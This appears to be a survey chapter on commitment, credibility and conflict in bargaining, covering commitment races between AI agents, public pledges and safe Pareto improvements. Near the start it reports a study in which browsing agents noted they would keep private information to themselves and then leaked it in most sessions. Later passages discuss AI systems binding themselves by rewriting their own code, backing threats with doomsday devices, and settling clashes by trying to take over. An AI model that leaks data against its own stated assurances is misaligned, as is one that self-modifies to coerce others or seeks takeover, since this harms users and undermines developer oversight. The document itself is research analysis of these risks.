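In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) apply forgetting to war by imagining that each country sends a general to inspect all the other's weapons. The generals agree on how a war would end, settle on those terms, and then take a pill that makes them forget what they saw. Neither country can then use the other's secrets in an attack. Human generals cannot forget on demand, but an AI delegate running on secure hardware might be able to. The country under inspection could still hide weapons or stage what the delegate sees. The settlement itself also reveals information, since a B that receives 72 must be strong.

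Forgetting doesn't always benefit the side whose information it protects. Schlegel and Sun describe a shopkeeper who sells to the same customer on two days. The customer values the product at the same amount each day, somewhere between 0 and 1, but the shopkeeper doesn't know the amount. If the shopkeeper remembers the first day, a customer who buys then will face a higher price on the second, so some customers wait, and the shopkeeper earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. A shopkeeper who is sure to forget charges 0.5 each day and earns an average of 0.5 in total. But the customer's average total gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, because that shopkeeper charges more on the first day.

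Deleting private information protects it better than a delegate's promise not to share it. *AgentTell* (2026) tested whether AI agents that browse the web give away private information through their later choices. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, but it still revealed the secret in 784 of them. One agent noted that it was moving to a new site without sharing the user's subscription plan, then opened that site's guide to the same plan.

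## How commitment and transparency can cause conflict

Proof and conditional commitments can make a peaceful agreement possible, but the two sides still have to settle on the same one. In the last war example, A prefers devices that give a weak B 42 and a strong B 72, while B prefers 50 and 80. If each side submits the devices it prefers, the devices do not recognise each other, and A and B fight. Their commitments are *incompatible*, meaning the two sides cannot honour both without conflict.

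### Two attempts to take everything

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize of 100 and will split it equally if neither is bound. Each can try to commit to taking the whole prize, and an attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. If only one side is bound, it gets everything. If both are bound, the bargain collapses and both get nothing. The expected payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B does not try | B tries |
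|---|---|---|
| **A does not try** | 50, 50 | 25, 75 |
| **A tries** | 75, 25 | 37.5, 37.5 |

Each side does better by trying to bind itself, whatever the other does. But when both try, a quarter of bargains collapse and each side expects 37.5, instead of the 50 it would get if neither tried. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting means trying to bind oneself. Asking for less would not protect A from a collapse, because any demand A makes clashes with B's demand for the whole prize.

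If each side's attempt to commit succeeds with probability q, the bargain collapses with probability q² and each side expects 50(1 − q²). Better commitment devices therefore hurt both sides when both have them. With q at 0.9, 81 per cent of bargains collapse and each side expects only 9.5. Yet each side wants a better device for itself. Raising A's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 increases A's expected payoff from 37.5 to 47.5 if B's chance is 0.5, and from 7.5 to 9.5 if B's chance is 0.9.

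In 2008, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen published a fuller model of this kind, in which the parties can choose any demand. Both parties still demand the whole prize in equilibrium, as Dutta (2011) explains in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*.

Commitment devices that never fail can be even worse. Suppose an attempt to commit always succeeds but costs 1. If B tries to commit, A would then rather give in than clash, so trying is no longer A's best choice in every case. In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each tries with probability 0.98 and 96 per cent of bargains collapse. In the other equilibria, one side tries and takes everything. *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) finds the same pattern in its own model and concludes that the only alternative to costly conflict is for one side to have strong authority over the other.

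### When greedy demands backfire

The economist Vincent Crawford was the first to analyze such clashes formally, in 1982. In his model, both sides announce demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. The loss turns out to be either nothing or more than the whole prize, so each side is in effect bound to its demand with some probability q.

Dutta finds that if q, the probability that a party is bound by its demand, is below one half, every equilibrium of a similar model carries some risk of collapse, whether or not the parties can see each other's costs. The reasoning is simplest when they can. Suppose both ask for 50, and A considers asking for almost everything. If A is bound and B is not, A gains nearly 50. If both are bound, A loses the 50 it would have had. If A is not bound, it can still accept B's offer of 50. The gain has probability q(1 − q) and the loss has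 probability q², so the larger demand raises A's expected share when q is below one half.

An equal split can last if attempts to commit succeed more than half the time. A party that has asked for 50 is then usually bound to that demand, which makes it dangerous for the other party to ask for more. In the simple model, a party that does not try to commit has no such protection.

All these results depend on the assumption that the chance of being bound stays the same whatever the parties demand. Dutta's main objection is that this chance should depend on the demands. Suppose a collapse leaves both sides with nothing, and A insists on 60, leaving 40 for B. B does better to back down as long as the penalty for doing so is less than 40. If A insists on 90, B will back down only if the penalty is less than 10. A larger demand from A therefore makes B more likely to hold firm.

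In Dutta's version, the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and each side learns both costs with a slight error. In equilibrium, neither side demands the whole prize. Bargaining also cannot collapse, provided that high costs are at least as common as they would be if all costs were equally likely.

The chance to bargain again also discourages excessive demands. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, studies parties who can make new demands after each failure and who face a penalty for backing down that grows with the size of the concession. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 and would both otherwise ask for 50, every unit conceded brings a penalty of 1, and waiting for the next round shrinks the prize by a tenth. If A asks for 60, B can accept 40 and take a penalty of 10, which leaves it with 30. If B holds out and they split the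 prize equally in the next round, B gets 45. So B holds out, and A gains nothing by asking for more. In this model, parties who would not stick to a wasteful plan agree immediately. In some other equilibria, they start with extreme demands and soften them over time.

If commitments lapse at random, the parties agree late instead of losing everything they were bargaining over. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), negotiators begin with incompatible offers and agree once one side's commitment lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse quickly.

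People have behaved less greedily in the laboratory than the simple model predicts. When Chlaß and Miettinen let both sides in their 12-euro experiment commit at the same time, most still committed to about half, with almost no losses in the later rounds. They also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which telling responders about the proposer's commitment did not change what the responders committed to. The temptation and the danger in the theory seem to have had little effect on these participants. But 12 euros have an obvious fair division, which a disputed border may lack. In *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, Miettinen (2022) calls for theories that take more account of institutions and of how people behave.

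The voting rule affects whether commitment causes conflict. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models groups whose members can declare in advance that they will reject any proposal below a certain share. If everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium in which the group wastes some of the gains, whereas under any majority rule every equilibrium is efficient, perhaps because the others can leave out a member who asks for too much.

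### When both sides make public pledges

Political leaders often lose support among voters if they back down from a public demand. Political scientists call this an *audience cost*. It can make an honest threat believable, which should help prevent wars caused by uncertainty about a leader's resolve. But leaders can also use audience costs to extract better terms.

Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar showed in 2005 that public pledges create a Prisoner's Dilemma when both negotiators would suffer similarly from breaking them. Each gains by making a high public demand, but both would be better off if neither could do so. Their later paper, *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, shows that when both sides in an international crisis use public pledges to gain leverage, war can occur in equilibrium even though neither has private information. This gives both governments a reason to prefer secret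 talks, whereas in Schelling's wage dispute only the firm wanted secrecy.

Dutta illustrates clashing pledges with the 2011 dispute between the Indian government and the activist Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. When the two sides made their demands, nobody knew which one the public would support. Hazare then drew an unprecedented following, so he would have lost a great deal of credibility by retreating. The government had less support to lose, and it backed down. The dispute might have lasted much longer if both had drawn enthusiastic crowds.

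### Commitment races

So far both sides have made their commitments in ignorance of each other. If one side learns of the other's commitment in time, it can give in and avoid a clash. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that a fight is worth 40 to each side and that A and B will split the prize equally if neither commits. Each can commit now to taking at least 59, or wait:

| | B waits | B commits |
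|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 41, 59 |
| **A commits** | 59, 41 | 40, 40 |

This is a game of Chicken. Compared with waiting, committing gains A 9 if B waits and loses it 1 if B also commits. Committing is better for A unless it thinks B is more than 90 per cent likely to commit. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, each commits with probability 0.9. Both commit, and so fight, 81 per cent of the time, and each side's expected payoff is 41.9.

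The side whose commitment becomes known first has Schelling's advantage, so each side has a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, applies this to agents that choose only by expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Whichever of two such agents commits first can largely control what the other does.

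An agent commits "first" in this sense only if the other learns of the commitment before making its own. If B commits on Monday and A commits on Tuesday without having heard about it, their commitments clash just as if they had made them at the same time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If verification takes time, both may do so before either learns of the other's commitment.

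Hurrying also leaves less time to think. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them but disagree about what counts as a fair demand. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

These rules can prescribe different divisions even in a simple case. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 hours of computing time, and B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could get, which is 100 hours for A and 50 for B, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has adopted the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B the Nash rule, A demands 67 hours and B demands 50, which is 17 more than there are. Each then regards the other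 as a bully and is committed to fighting, although both only meant to protect themselves.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make wiser commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit from learning more before committing, but each is tempted to commit while it still knows little. Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that an AI could bind itself by changing its own code, which people cannot do, and that it might be harder to retaliate against. He does not claim to be certain that the problem is serious.

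The danger depends heavily on how destructive a fight is. If a fight were worth nothing to either side, A would lose 41 rather than 1 by clashing, so it would commit only if B was less than 18 per cent likely to commit. In the random equilibrium, fights would then occur about 3 per cent of the time instead of 81 per cent. Agents are more careful when fights are more destructive, but each fight that does occur is worse.

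### Refusing to observe

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) sets out a framework for such races in which agents can think, learn and make partial commitments over time. Two agents, Alice and Bob, will eventually bargain over a resource through programs that can take each other into account. T is the first time each agent knows the single program the other has committed to. After T, the programs exchange demands and policies for what to do if bargaining fails. They then either divide the resource or lock in incompatible demands and carry out those policies.

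Most of the strategy takes place before T, when each agent can do three things:

- It can commit to limits on its program, for example by promising never to accept less than half or by handing its later decisions to a successor.
- It can open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments.
- It can prepare, by thinking more or by developing better ways to commit.

An agent might close the channel through which it would learn of another agent's commitments, so that they can't influence it. Suppose Alice wants to use a program that insists on an equal split, but she cannot commit to it yet, while Bob could commit to demanding 59 today. If Alice will learn of Bob's commitment, she will accept 41, so Bob has a reason to make it. If Bob sees that she has closed her channel and will insist on 50 whatever he does, committing to 59 would lead to a fight, which is worth 40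 to him, so he does better to accept 50.

In Morgan and Várdy's model, the leader loses the leader's advantage when the cost of looking keeps the follower from checking the leader's move. Alice's refusal to look has the same effect on Bob, but only if he learns about it before he commits and believes that she cannot secretly look. If she could, she would give in after finding that he had committed.

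DiGiovanni warns that Bob may close his channel too. Each could then commit without knowing what the other has done, which is how clashes arise in a commitment race. Alice loses only 1 if she mistakenly fights instead of accepting 41, but she would lose all 41 if a fight destroyed the prize. Refusing to observe is therefore much riskier when fights are very destructive.

The framework leaves out private information, commitments that may fail, third parties and the choices of the agents' developers. It does not assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium or know how likely each other's commitments are, which suits a commitment race because agents act before they can check their expectations. But the framework is qualitative, so it does not predict how often agents would clash.

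### Whether better credibility reduces losses

The other side has less reason to test a threat that is more credible. But Clifton points out that greater credibility could also encourage agents to make more threats, and so increase the total losses from conflict.

Both effects appear in the earlier example where A and B hold 50 each and A can bind itself to fight unless B pays 5. Suppose some targets refuse because they do not understand or believe the threat. As before, threatening is worthwhile for A only if more than two thirds of targets pay. Each fight wastes 20 in total.

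| Targets who believe the threat and pay | Does A make threats? | Fights | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | no | none | 0 |
| 70% | yes | 30% of cases | 6 |
| 80% | yes | 20% of cases | 4 |
| 100% | yes | none | 0 |

Raising credibility from 60 to 70 per cent causes fights, and raising it further prevents them. Even at 100 per cent, B is 5 worse off than if A could not make threats. Clifton does not estimate where real agents would fall on this scale, so the argument shows only that a partial improvement can do harm.

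The outcome is worse when both sides can bind themselves. In the simple model where both try to take everything, losses keep growing as commitment devices improve. Clifton notes that neither perfect credibility nor perfect disclosure removes this problem, because agents may still have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

### Why promises may be easier to verify than threats

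The danger would be smaller if agents could make promises credible more easily than threats. Leskelä expects that they could, because the target of a threat has little reason to help verify it. She compares this with human law, where a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill his hostages.

The argument is convincing before a threat exists. If A knows that B will not examine its commitments, A has little reason to bind itself to fight. But once A may already be bound, B can gain by looking. In the earlier example where 30 per cent of As were proud enough to fight, B's expected payoff was 47 if it could not see A's type and 48.5 if it could, so finding out whether the threat was real was worth 1.5 to B. But if A expects B to check, A has a reason to make the threat real. B therefore does best if it can commit not to look, and Alice faces the same problem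 with her channel.

If B reads A's whole program to check a promise, B will also see any threats it contains. The asymmetry is stronger if A can prove the promise separately, or if B can insist on seeing nothing else. Leskelä suggests that agents who build an arbitrator to verify commitments could forbid its use for extortion, since most of them would expect to lose from extortion.

Leskelä's exception for simple automatic devices limits the asymmetry further, so the asymmetry offers less protection against a bomb with a timer than against an elaborate blackmail plan.

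### Giving a clash another round

Agents could try to avoid clashes by making commitments that lapse when they are incompatible. For instance, A could commit to 59 unless it finds that B has also committed to 59. But B could then commit to 59 unconditionally, and A would give way. The Center on Long-Term Risk observes that an agent who foresees this may prefer a commitment with no exceptions.

Clifton suggests that both sides could instead commit to settle a clash through another round of bargaining, with a further round if that one fails. In the simple model where a quarter of bargains collapse, one extra round would raise each side's expected payoff from 37.5 to 46.9, and two would raise it to 49.2. These figures assume that delay doesn't reduce the payoffs and that each side's chance of binding itself stays the same in every round.

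However, a smaller penalty for clashing can lead to more clashes. In the commitment race, each side expected 41.9 when a clash was worth 40. Suppose an extra round makes a clash worth 41.5 to each side. Committing is then better than waiting whatever the other side does, since a side that waits gets only 41 if the other commits. Both sides therefore always commit and get 41.5 each, less than the 41.9 they expected before. The extra round helps only if it makes a clash worth more than 41.9.

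### Safe Pareto improvements

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as under their original strategies, whatever those strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. The agents make the same demands as before but settle any clash less destructively, so they do not have to agree on what is fair.

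Suppose A and B have both committed to 59 and would each get 40 from fighting. They could let a lottery decide who gets the territory, with the same odds as the war. Each then expects 50, but as with the earlier coin toss, both must be bound to accept the result. Alternatively, they could simulate the war and agree to honour the outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent, though not an exact one.

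DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how programs could do this. They begin with two AI assistants that are arranging a meeting for their owners:

| Time slot | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No meeting | 0 | 0 |

A's assistant might always insist on slot 1 because it expects B's to be flexible. This is better for A than giving in to an assistant that always insists, as long as B's assistant is more than 25 per cent likely to be flexible. B may reason the same way about slot 2. If both are too optimistic, they don't meet, even though each assistant could have read the other's program and adapted to it.

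A *renegotiation program* adds a safeguard to the original program, which is called its default:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, it proposes another outcome that would leave neither side worse off.
4. If both programs propose the same outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

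In the example, the two sides would hold out for different slots under the defaults and get 0 each, but both programs could propose slot 3, which gives each side 1. With a given pair of defaults, neither side can do worse than it would have done under them, because the programs depart from the defaults only for an outcome at least as good for both.

A *surrogate goal* redirects threats toward something harmless. Suppose A threatens to burn B's crops unless B pays, and burning them would cost A 5 and B 30. B could hand its decisions to a successor that also dislikes something harmless, such as A running simulations of clouds. The successor must be as likely to pay to prevent the simulations as to save the crops. If running the simulations would cost A only 4, A will prefer to threaten to run them. The successor pays as often as B would have, but if it refuses and A carries out the threat,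 the crops survive.

### Whether each side would agree to them

Even if both sides gain from a safe Pareto improvement, each may worry that accepting it will weaken its position. If B knows that a clash with A will lead to a lottery rather than a war, B may demand more. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side does at least as well on average by using some renegotiation program instead of its default program, if it is sure that the other side will not punish it for doing so. Not punishing means that when renegotiation fails, the other side's program responds just as it would have responded to the default.

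They defend this assumption by arguing that there is no obvious reason to punish an agent for offering a fallback that it withdraws if the other side becomes greedier. But the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that agents might use cruder information. An agent might simply demand more from every agent that uses safe Pareto improvements.

Each side also needs to know that the other will not demand more because the improvement is available. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two precise versions of this condition. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. *Foreknowledge independence* requires an agent to make the demand it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side would not take part. Suppose A demands 60 from everyone because it expects most clashes to end in a lottery, but would have demanded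 50 if it had known that B would refuse the lottery. A meets the first condition but not the second, and B faces a higher demand because of a lottery it refused.

The two sides may also want different improvements. In the scheduling example, A could propose slot 1 to resolve the clash and B could propose slot 2, which brings back the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, and the set can depend on what the other program announces. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap.

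They prove that, under similar assumptions about punishment, each side does at least as well on average by using a program that guarantees each side its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one side without being worse for the other. In the scheduling example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, so the guarantee is worth 1 to each side. A can safely accept this guarantee for B because B would get at least as much by letting A have slot 1, so B gains nothing by being stubborn.

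This guarantee does not always prevent conflict. When A and B divide the prize of 100, one efficient outcome gives everything to B, so the least A could get from an efficient outcome is nothing. A fight is worth 40 to A, so the guarantee does not prevent it. The guarantee matters when conflict would be worse than surrender. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence and the other demands 80 per cent, with a doomsday device to punish refusal. They could keep these demands but agree that, if the demands clash, each system will try to take over without using such devices.

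### Remaining objections

The proofs assume that the agents commit independently and can check exactly how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. In a commitment race, an agent may announce its commitment early to influence the other side, and it may not be able to verify much. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without simultaneous commitment, but lists this as an open problem. It also says that the program behind the guarantee needs fixing because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which encourages the other side to bargain harder.

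Oesterheld has raised a more basic difficulty. A safe Pareto improvement may make both sides better off than if their delegates bargained in the usual way, but it is not necessarily better than every other instruction they could give. One side might do better still by telling its delegate to demand less, or by making a firm commitment of its own. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to answer this by starting from any programs the agents might have chosen, but their answer still depends on assumptions about what each side believes.

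Agents could also lose the chance to use safe Pareto improvements, such as surrogate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal unless the developers had allowed an exception for that case. The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely. In April 2026, it reported that the models it had tried were mostly poor at reasoning about them.

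Another problem is that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the goal when it sets its demands cares about the threats those demands may provoke. But if it makes a bold demand first and adopts the goal later, it can expect other agents to direct their threats at something it did not care about when it chose the demand. The need to adopt the goal first would give agents one more reason to commit early.
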